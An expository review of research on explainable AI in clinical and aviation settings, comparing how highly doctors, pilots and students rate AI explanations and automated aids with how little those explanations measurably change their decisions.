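# Why people rate AI explanations as valuable yet often decide without them

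## What it means to value an explanation and to use one

An AI explanation is anything presented with an AI system's output to show why the system gave it, such as a list of influential inputs, a coloured region on a scan or a paragraph of reasons. Designers add explanations so that people can judge an output instead of taking it on faith, and the field that develops them is called explainable AI. People who work with AI advice usually say they want explanations, but they may not use them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care doctors prescribe for simulated patients while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations. A sample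 of 19 is too small to rule out a modest correlation.

*Stated use* is what people say about an explanation's value or their reliance on it, while *revealed use* is what their gaze, clicks, reading time or changed decisions show. Comparing the two takes some care because "explanation" and "use" can each mean several things.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a model recommends admitting a 74-year-old woman with Covid-19 to hospital. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied models for this decision at a hospital in Pavia. The examples below use some of those models' inputs, but the patient and her numbers are invented.

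| Kind | What the doctor might see beside "admit" |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Bars for the inputs that weighed most: respiratory failure +25 points, age +10, normal white-cell count −5 |
| Heat map | Her chest X-ray with part of the left lung coloured red |
| Similar cases | The three past patients who most shaped the model's output |
| Counterfactual | "With half this level of C-reactive protein, the output would have been: home" |
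| Rule or small decision tree | "If respiratory failure and age over 70, then admit" |
| Comparison of options | The predicted outcome of admission next to that of home care |
| Visible model | The model's own formula, with the weight of every input |
| Reasoning trace | The step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, also called chain-of-thought |

Feature importance is the most common type of explanation in the clinical studies, usually in a form called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this patient and its average output. The inputs' contributions add up to that gap, so if the average risk is 30 percent, the bars in the table give 30 + 25 + 10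 − 5 = 60 percent. A long bar for age means that the model's output depends heavily on age, but it does not prove that age is making this patient ill.

A model that people can read directly serves as its own explanation. SHAP bars and small trees usually come from a second calculation on a model too complex to read, and that calculation can misrepresent the model. Bergomi and colleagues found that their tree explanations agreed with 48 of the 50 complex-model outputs they checked.

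### Five steps inside the word "use"

A doctor who says "I use the explanations" could mean that they are available to her, that she opens them, looks at them or understands them, or that they change what she decides. People can stop at any of these steps. *Consultation* means opening an explanation and attending to it before deciding. *Influence* is the change in a decision that the explanation itself causes, beyond any effect of the AI's recommendation.

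Many people who have access to AI explanations don't regularly look at them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital that had introduced an AI system for scheduling shifts. By the third month, 148 of them had adopted the system. Every nurse could see SHAP explanations of her own assignments, but only 82 viewed them regularly, meaning at least once per scheduling cycle. These nurses were also more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but the study doesn't establish whether reading explanations made nurses more satisfied or satisfied nurses read more explanations. The researchers also didn't measure whether the 82 understood the explanations.

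People may skip an explanation even when it is already on the screen. Bergomi and colleagues recorded two clinicians thinking aloud as they worked through ten cases, each with three explanations. The clinicians spent about 17 seconds on the SHAP chart and more than 30 on the decision tree. They often skipped the third, a network diagram of probabilities, because they found it hard to follow.

Looking at an explanation does not guarantee understanding it either, so an eye tracker can record plenty of attention from someone who is still confused. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed intensive-care clinicians a feature-importance chart for an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment. One clinician had assumed that the recommendation was based on central venous pressure, but found a kidney measure on the chart instead. The clinician described spending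 extra mental energy guessing where the advice came from.

The break between understanding and deciding is the best documented, thanks to a series of large experiments. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people online to price New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a simple formula with two inputs and visible weights, while others saw a black box with eight inputs. The predictions for each apartment were the same. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, and the error in their guess, |*m* − *u*<sub>m</sub>|, measured how well they understood the model, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u*<sub>m</sub> is the guess. They then saw *m* and gave their own price *u*<sub>a</sub>, so |*m* − *u*<sub>a</sub>| measured how far they departed from the prediction.

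People with the clear formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ten ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the black box did, although following them would on average have made their prices more accurate. They also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their prices did not reflect this. In a rerun with 750 people and lower house prices, the difference in confidence disappeared, but people with the clear formula again understood the model better and followed it no more closely. In a third experiment, people gave prices before and after they saw the prediction. How far each person moved towards it was calculated as |*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>| / |*m* − *u*<sub>1</sub>|, where *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the person's first and second prices and *m* is the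 model's. The result is 0 for someone who keeps their first price and 1 for someone who adopts the model's. Again the two groups did not meaningfully differ.

This is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary cases. The first experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of $50,000 or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. Transparency also changed some decisions. When the model priced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to that price than people who could not.

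Agreement with an AI is a poor measure of its influence. *Adherence* is how close a final decision comes to the AI's recommendation, and it includes everyone who would have made the same choice anyway. Sivaraman and colleagues had 24 clinicians each treat four patients: one without AI, one with only a recommendation, one with a feature-importance chart added, and one with a ranking of alternative treatments. Clinicians' choices matched the AI's about 42 percent of the time in all three AI conditions, and 33 percent of the time when they had not seen its recommendation. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the AI, and the explanations had no visible effect beyond that of the recommendation alone. But with 24 decisions per condition, each decision shifts the rate by four points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

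Explanations can also lead people to reject the AI's advice. One clinician in the same experiment studied the chart, could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over drugs that raise blood pressure, and rejected the advice. The clinician consulted the explanation and was influenced by it, but a count of agreements records this case as a failure to follow the advice.

### What a rating can mean

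Sivaraman and colleagues found that the feature-importance chart raised clinicians' usefulness ratings by 0.83 of a point on a seven-point scale. However, the clinicians were rating the recommendation, not the chart. They also all met the conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain part of the rise. Even without these limitations, the rise could be interpreted in several ways.

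People may rate an explanation as valuable because they like it. A tidy bar chart is pleasant to read, and much of the praise for SHAP in preference studies is for its simple look.

A person who rates an explanation as valuable may be expressing reassurance. One clinician said that the AI "made me feel better about that decision", and Sivaraman and colleagues counted this person among the seven whose decisions the AI never meaningfully influenced. Reassurance is a real benefit to someone who makes hard choices all day, and it doesn't require them to change their decision.

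People may also rate an explanation highly because they want the option of seeing it. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* reports that perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during heart surgery, said recommendations should be optional and unobtrusive. Someone who thinks this way can sincerely value an explanation but rarely open it.

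Under the most demanding interpretation, doctors who rate an explanation are expressing a belief about their own reasoning. Bergomi and colleagues asked doctors whether they agreed with the statement "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand." To answer accurately, doctors must know what they would have decided without the explanation, which they cannot observe. The researchers could not check this either, because they asked for each doctor's decision only after the doctor had seen all the explanations.

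Behind the phrase "clinicians find explanations useful" there are thus three claims that need different evidence:

- Average ratings are high. A questionnaire is enough to establish this.
- Ratings predict behaviour. This takes a rating and a behavioural record from each person.
- Explanations alter decisions. This takes a comparison between people who receive a recommendation with its explanation and people who receive the same recommendation bare.

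None of these three claims implies another. If every doctor gives the top score, the average is perfect, but the scores predict nothing because they do not vary. An explanation that nobody likes may still change minds. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists who reviewed sample reports on heartbeats agreed that the SHAP-based report "increases trust". This supports the claim about averages but is not evidence for or against the other two.

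### How strong the demand is

People wanted explanations from computer advisers before most of today's technology existed. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. Of 15 possible demands, physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42 on a scale from −2 to +2. The demand that it never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. That item asked for perfection, and a physician can want an accurate system without insisting on an infallible one, so the scores don't show that physicians cared more about reasons than about accuracy. The sample was also sympathetic to medical computing, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on it and the other 61 were those who replied out of 149 approached. Nearly half had no computing experience, so the ratings show what physicians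 wanted, not how they used such systems.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses, who also valued explanations, but mainly for complex or unfamiliar cases and for junior staff. Half wanted them simple, concise and optional. The researchers also showed them cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert, or ranked the reasons differently. The differences bothered them little as long as the alert was right. Most would treat an explanation as a prompt to examine the patient, for which a roughly right explanation is enough.

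Researchers who study preferences ask people which explanation they like best, and so assume that they want one. People tend to choose SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who mostly preferred SHAP to counterfactuals and rules. SHAP was also the favourite of the ten clinicians in Pavia whom Bergomi and colleagues studied, though infectious-disease specialists chose it 72 percent of the time and emergency doctors only 44 percent. One emergency doctor liked that the decision tree resembled the mental flowcharts of his specialty. The Pavia clinicians agreed with the AI in 86 percent of cases, although the researchers had deliberately made half of its predictions wrong. Accepting wrong advice in this way is called *over-reliance*. The study had no group working without explanations,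 so nobody can tell whether the explanations contributed to it.

Demand for explanations also falls when people are offered accuracy instead. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares two surveys of the public. Dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6 against 20.6 percent), but when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable medical system, 86 to 92 percent chose the more accurate one. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians about reading heart traces. Most similarly had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer, so long as it was highly accurate. "I actually want to know less," one emergency doctor said of clinical practice, explaining that they were already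 overwhelmed.

Even people who ask for explanations are not always happier when they get them. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, recruited 23 health professionals to decide whether cancer patients with Covid-19 needed admission. Beforehand, 20 of them wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 21 called explanations of individual recommendations important. They judged five cases with only the model's score, then five more with a feature-importance chart and a plot of past patients, and answered the same questions after each set. Satisfaction, trust and understanding did not rise significantly, though the study could have missed a modest average benefit because the group was small and the explained cases always came second. Individual answers changed in both directions. With explanations,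 22 percent felt more reassured and 35 percent less. On whether the tool helped them make safe decisions, 26 percent rated it higher than before and 26 percent lower.

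## Intensive-care doctors choosing drug doses

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and intensive-care doctors try to restore it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, and doctors who see the same information prescribe very different amounts. Researchers therefore can't mark a dose as right or wrong, as they could a diagnosis, but they can record how it changes when a doctor sees advice.

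The AI Clinician, a well-known source of such advice, is a system trained on the hospital records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. It uses a patient's measurements over a four-hour block to assign her to one of 750 groups of similar patients. For each group, it recommends the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses that it estimates will give the best chance of survival.

### Doses with and without reasons

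Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each on a computer. The doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. The first four patients were practice and were the same for everyone. For the other twelve, the doctor saw the patient's data under one of four conditions:

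- no further information (the baseline);
- a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the AI Clinician's recommended doses;
- the recommended doses with a feature-importance explanation.

Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the advice on doses from the effect of the patient's needs.

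The AI Clinician puts each patient in the group whose average measurements are closest to the patient's own, and the explanation listed the five measurements closest to that average. This gave a reason for placing the patient in the group, but not for giving patients in that group a particular dose. Even the reason for the placement could be weak, because a measurement may be close to the average of many groups. Several doctors commented afterwards that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

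| Shown with the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The shift is the absolute difference between the doses in each condition and the baseline doses for the same patient. Doses in both AI conditions differed significantly from the baseline, while those in the condition with other doctors' doses did not. The AI's recommendation therefore changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation did not visibly increase that change.

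The shifts varied widely, with standard deviations of 83 ml/h for the recommendation alone and 60 ml/h for the recommendation with an explanation. If those figures describe the spread across the 24 patients, the 5 ml/h difference has a margin of error of roughly 40 ml/h either way. That is precise enough to rule out that explaining the advice doubles its effect, but not that it raises or lowers the effect by a third.

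The 90 ml/h gap also ignores direction, so it doesn't measure how far the AI pulled doctors towards its own dose. Two groups of doctors never prescribe identical amounts, so a gap measured this way will be above zero even when the extra information has no effect. When doctors saw other doctors' doses, the gap was 70 ml/h, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Much of the 90 ml/h may likewise be ordinary disagreement between doctors.

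The experiment did not record gaze or clicks, so it did not measure whether doctors consulted the explanations. The time they spent on each case is only weak evidence. Doctors who had an explanation took four seconds longer than those who had only the recommendation, and times did not differ significantly across the four conditions. Four seconds might be enough to skim a list of five items, and doctors could also have read the list instead of some of the patient's data. Probably few of them studied the explanation at length on top of their usual work.

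Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Trainees gave them 2.22 on average and senior doctors gave them 1.97. On average, the doctors thought little of the explanations and the explanations changed little, so this group does not fit the pattern of valuing explanations but deciding without them. They gave higher ratings to the idea of seeing the AI's doses and other doctors' doses side by side (2.98 from trainees and 2.39 from senior doctors), although none of them had tried that combination in the experiment.

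Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the explained recommendations than doctors who rated them as less useful. The researchers infer that usefulness ratings did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced prescriptions, and they question whether self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

### Why adherence is a poor stand-in for influence

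That inference goes further than the data, because the researchers compared the ratings with adherence, measured as the distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's, not with the explanation's influence.

Suppose that the AI recommends 500 ml/h of fluid for a patient and that four invented doctors respond as follows.

| Doctor | Dose with no advice | Dose with the bare recommendation | Dose with the explanation added | Final distance from the AI's dose | Change due to the explanation | Usefulness rating |
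|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A agreed from the start | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B found the reasons convincing | 200 | 200 | 500 | 0 | +300 | 5 |
| C found the reasons absurd | 200 | 500 | 200 | 300 | −300 | 5 |
| D never moved | 200 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 1 |

The ratings accurately reflect whether the explanation changed each doctor's dose. B and C, whose doses changed because of it, gave it the highest rating, and A and D, whose doses didn't, gave it the lowest. Yet the correlation between the ratings and the distance from the AI's dose is zero. A researcher who saw only the ratings and distances might wrongly conclude that the doctors didn't know what had helped them.

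No experiment can show what dose a real doctor would choose for the same patient under every condition, because a doctor can't unread an explanation. The 2023 experiment could therefore estimate the explanation's effect on the average dose, but not the effect on each doctor's dose, which is required to test for a correlation with ratings. The individual adherence figures must also have been noisy. If the twelve cases were divided evenly among the four conditions, each figure came from only three patients.

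The lack of correlation suggests that a hospital could not use these ratings to predict which doctors will prescribe close to the AI's dose, but it doesn't show that the doctors misjudged what had helped them.

The comparison of average doses is better evidence that the explanation had little influence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. It could still mislead if the explanation pushed some doctors towards the AI's dose and others away, as with B and C. Doctors' doses for the same patient would then probably scatter differently once the explanation appeared. Nagendran and colleagues found that doses scattered more when the suggestion was above the baseline average and less when it was below, whether doctors saw other doctors' doses, the AI's recommendation alone or the recommendation with an explanation. This shows no sign of large opposing effects, though it isn't a direct test for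 them.

Several things could explain the weak effect. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was willing to change their dose. The explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Doctors who make many laborious decisions in a row may also settle early into a habit of using or skipping the explanation. The complaints about plausibility point to a harder problem. Systems like the AI Clinician appeal partly because they may find patterns that doctors can't see, but an accurate explanation of such a pattern may look wrong to a doctor because it is unfamiliar.

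Other sepsis experiments also show that doctors often respond to advice without adopting it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, half of the 24 clinicians kept only the parts of recommendations they liked. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, these 12 clinicians agreed with its advice on fluid or on vasopressors, but not on both. One clinician wanted to start with fluid and add the recommended vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. The experiment recorded only one decision per patient, so it could not count advice that a doctor had postponed rather than rejected.

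In the same experiment, the AI's advice may have moved clinicians away from their usual choices without leading them to adopt the AI's. Clinicians made the choice favoured by most senior doctors in 63 percent of decisions without the AI and in 50 percent with it. Of the 36 decisions with the AI that differed from the seniors' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI's recommendation. The drop from 63 to 50 percent was not statistically significant, and some of it is an artefact, because the researchers worked out the seniors' choice from decisions made without the AI.

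*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined partial agreement on a larger scale. In the study, 228 American critical-care physicians each received four to six difficult cases. For each case, they chose from a grid of treatments that each combined a fluid plan with a vasopressor plan. A panel of five specialists had rated every option beforehand. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and another saw options to avoid.

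The AI's advice on these cases was often poor. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8 percent of the time, but those who saw it did so 56.3 percent of the time. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from those who saw the recommendation.

Physicians overcame the poor advice partly by adjusting it. When the single recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid in 38.8 percent of decisions, compared with 25.5 percent for physicians without AI. They might, for instance, accept the fluid plan and adjust the vasopressors. When the recommendation was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without AI (21.3 against 48.7 percent). The increase under poor advice was not significant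 on its own, but the difference between the two patterns was. Under poor advice, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

A tally of "followed" and "not followed" would record all of these adjustments as rejections. Some physicians would have chosen a treatment close to the recommended one without any help, so a single decision can't show whether the advice influenced it. Only a comparison with unaided physicians can. Sivaraman and colleagues varied the format of the advice and did not test explanations. Their result shows that measuring adherence can miss the influence of a recommendation, and there is no obvious reason why it would be better at detecting the influence of an explanation.

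### Where the doctors looked

The team that ran the 2023 experiment also recorded doctors' gaze in its next one, held in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Two papers describe this later experiment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. The eye-tracking paper by Nagendran and colleagues covers only the 19 whose gaze was successfully recorded. Because those 19 are among the 38, the papers do not confirm each other independently. Senior doctors made up 55 percent of the full group but only 32 percent of those with gaze data.

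Each doctor went on a mock ward round of six patients with sepsis. The room had a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, and a member of the research team played the nurse. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen by the bed then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the doctor could revise the prescription.

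The AI was fictitious. The researchers had written its recommendations themselves, and for each doctor four were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to raise the vasopressor dose dramatically for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The explanations were of kinds that designers use for real systems of this type:

- a sentence comparing the AI's estimated value of the recommended doses with that of the alternatives;
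- the predicted change in short-term mortality after the dose change;
- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI during training.

The eye-tracking glasses counted fixations, moments when the eye rests on one place. The table gives the average number, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Area | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
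|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (593–814) | 962 (861–1,063) |
| Each explanation | 75 (59–90) | 94 (77–111) |

Doctors fixated on the screen 37 percent more when the advice was unsafe. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference reliably.

Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, but their averages suggest that the explanations received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. Multiplying the average for each explanation by four gives 300 fixations under safe advice and 376 under unsafe advice, about two-fifths of all fixations on the screen in both cases. That rise could be chance, but the data don't show that doctors turned away from the explanations when the advice looked dangerous.

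Judging by their gaze, the doctors also consulted the explanations in general. The researchers divided each area's share of the doctor's gaze by the share of the view it filled. An area that received 8 percent of the gaze and filled 2 percent of the view would score 4, and chance alone would give a score of 1. The four explanations scored between 3.3 and 6.1, compared with 12.5 for the vital-signs monitor, 1.6 for the paper chart and 1.3 for the mannequin. Gaze can't establish that the doctors understood what they saw.

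The doctors in the later experiment gave an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the ratings in the 2023 experiment would be about 1.0 and 1.2 on the same scale. Both experiments asked intensive-care doctors about explained advice on sepsis doses. But they used different explanations, settings and participants, so it is unclear which difference led the later group to give much higher ratings. Whether doctors find explanations useful seems to depend heavily on which explanations and which doctors are studied.

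Ratings and gaze also showed no statistically significant correlation for any of the four explanations individually. With 19 doctors, though, a correlation weaker than about 0.46 would not reach significance.

Gaze and ratings might also diverge even if doctors rate explanations accurately, because text takes longer to read than a chart, whether or not either helps. The past cases, which were mostly text, had the highest gaze score of the four explanations, at 6.1, but the lowest rating, at 1.4. The list of important inputs, which was mostly graphical, had the lowest gaze score. If a doctor reads three past cases, finds nothing useful and gives the explanation a low rating, her gaze and her rating will disagree even though she has used the explanation and judged it fairly.

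### How doctors caught the unsafe advice

Designers often hope that explanations will protect people from bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues describe the expectation that a doctor who receives an unsafe recommendation will read the explanation, notice a flaw or find nothing to justify the dose, and reject the advice. They doubt that finding such a problem leads doctors to reject the advice. They cite an earlier experiment with non-clinicians in which AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference.

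The doctors in the simulation rejected most of the unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues asked whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to administer it automatically. They said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent for unsafe advice also counts cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion.

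Nobody knows how much the explanations contributed, because every doctor saw them. Measuring their effect would require a group that received the same unsafe recommendations without explanations. Doctors' attention to the explanations did not clearly rise when the advice was unsafe, so the gaze data offer little support for the hope that explanations help doctors catch bad advice. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often, though one might expect them to if they were trying to work out what had gone wrong.

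The doctors may not have needed to read the explanations. Each had assessed the patient and committed to a dose before seeing the recommendation, and the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe recommendations extreme. A doctor who has just settled on a small dose of noradrenaline can see that a huge one is wrong without an explanation. If the errors were subtler, doctors might miss more of them, and a good explanation would have more chance to help.

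The design made it even harder for the explanations to help. Each patient's four explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who was alarmed by a dose and turned to them found nothing specific to that dose. The researchers chose this to keep the experiment small, because varying the quality of the explanations would have required many more conditions, and they list it among the limitations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an explanation that reflects the AI's actual error would expose it. It also doesn't show the effect of each explanation separately, because all four appeared together.

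This experiment measured influence better than the 2023 one in one respect, because it did not count doctors as influenced if they already agreed with the AI. Each doctor named a dose before seeing the AI screen, and the researchers calculated what share of the distance to the recommended dose the doctor then moved, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. The measure is erratic when the recommended dose is close to the initial one, because a trivial change then produces a large score. It also combines the effect of the recommendation with that of the four explanations. The 19 doctors' influence scores were not strongly correlated with how much they had looked at the screen, so it is unclear whether the explanations had any effect of their own.

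The researchers also calculated adherence, or how close the final doses were to the recommended ones, but this measure can be misleading. Final fluid doses differed from the safe recommendations by an average of 171 ml/h and from the unsafe ones by 155 ml/h, so by fluid alone, doctors followed unsafe advice slightly more closely. For vasopressors, the differences were 0.04 and 0.30 mcg/kg/min respectively, which fits the fact that doctors stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that some recommendations were unsafe for only one of the two drugs. A doctor could reject such a recommendation and still prescribe a similar amount of fluid.

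Doctors changed at least one dose in 46 percent of cases after seeing the AI screen, but the advice also affected whether they wanted a second opinion. They wanted one in 40 percent of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57 percent after seeing an unsafe one. Junior doctors were slightly less likely than seniors to stop unsafe advice outright, but they asked for help far more often (70 versus 28 percent). As a result, juniors stopped or escalated 94 percent of unsafe advice and seniors 91 percent.

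A colleague could also persuade a doctor to accept an unsafe recommendation. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's decision about whether to stop the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had intended to stop a dangerous recommendation but then let it through.

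## Airline pilots and a false engine-fire warning

An airliner's warning system can tell the crew that an engine is on fire without giving reasons. The crew can check the message against other signs, such as the engine's gauges. These signs are close to an explanation, but they are evidence of whether the message is true rather than why the system gave it. Most of the research on pilots measures whether people check such evidence. It also concerns conventional automation, and much of it dates from the 1990s.

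A gauge that works independently of the warning system can show that a warning is false, whereas an AI's explanation can describe the AI accurately and still leave a doctor unsure whether the advice is correct. A pilot who skips the gauge may therefore lose more than a doctor who skips the explanation. The gauge may also be easier to miss, since an explanation usually appears beside the advice.

*Automation bias* means following or waiting for an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong message from the aid, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it.

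### The engine that was not on fire

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1998. Professional pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the trip, the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. Before the flights, the pilots had been reminded that a real fire would show up in five other indicators. According to the trade magazine Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

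Many of the pilots may not have been aware of the conflict between what they said and what they did. When they described how they had reached their decisions, pilots tended to "remember" signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A pilot who believes she saw a second indicator can sincerely say that she would never act on the message alone. The false memory could have formed during the emergency, when she expected to see signs of a fire, or later, when she had to explain what she had done. Either way, a researcher who had only interviewed the pilots would have concluded that they cross-checked the warning.

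Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, to make them more careful, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors, so in this case self-reports did correlate with behaviour. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test, and pilots may have described themselves as accountable because they had checked carefully.

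The result for the false fire does not by itself show how much the automation contributed, because some pilots might shut down a healthy engine in a confusing emergency whatever equipment they had. An older experiment by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani compared automated and traditional checklists. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent of them did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. The automated checklist therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the errors among the pilots who used it.

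Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a similar simulation with professional pilots in crews of two, as on airliners. Automation bias remained a problem, even though one pilot might have been expected to catch the other's mistake. The researchers did not test pilots flying alone under the same conditions, so their experiment can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Wrong directives and perfect gauges

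A pilot has some reason to trust a fire warning, since real ones are nearly always worth obeying and cockpit gauges can fail too. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran experiments with students in which these reasons did not apply. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes a simplified flight task in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. Meanwhile, they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. If they missed a gauge in its red zone, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

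Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They learned at the start that it could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid missed six of the 100 events in a session and gave wrong directives on another six. On average the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nine of the 39 whose results were analysed followed all six.

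Adherence is a better measure of influence here than in the sepsis experiments, where it was a poor one. Nobody has a reason to press the button for a gauge in its normal range, so a student who presses it when the aid recommends it has almost certainly been influenced by the aid.

The students followed the aid even though they believed it made mistakes. They guessed that its directives were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they could have checked them at a glance against gauges that were never wrong. They also made no obvious use of the effort they saved. They tracked the target no better than students without the aid and found the task just as difficult.

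Relying on the aid helped students overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it, compared with about 84 without it. But of the six events that the aid missed, students who had it overlooked an average of 2.44, while students without it overlooked only 0.18.

Unlike the intensive-care doctors' ratings, the students' opinions of the aid matched their behaviour. The more they agreed that it helped them to respond accurately, the more of its wrong directives they tended to follow (a correlation of 0.59). The same was true of agreeing that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). Both correlations are strong for a group of 39. The questions were about the aid as a whole and handing work over to it, which is closer to what the experiment recorded than a general question about whether an explanation is useful. The students also answered afterwards, so some may have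 based their opinions on how they had just behaved.

### A reminder, an order, a second person and a warning

If people follow wrong directives because they forget to check them, a reminder should help. Skitka tested this and three other remedies with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. Each crew also received one of three sets of instructions.

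| What the crew was told | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| You must check, and here are the two errors people tend to make with such aids | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The "Verify" prompt, a second person and the order to check did not significantly reduce the number of wrong directives that crews followed. Only the training, which described commission and omission errors and how to prevent them, reduced that number, and crews with the training still followed more than two wrong directives in six. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in a journal.

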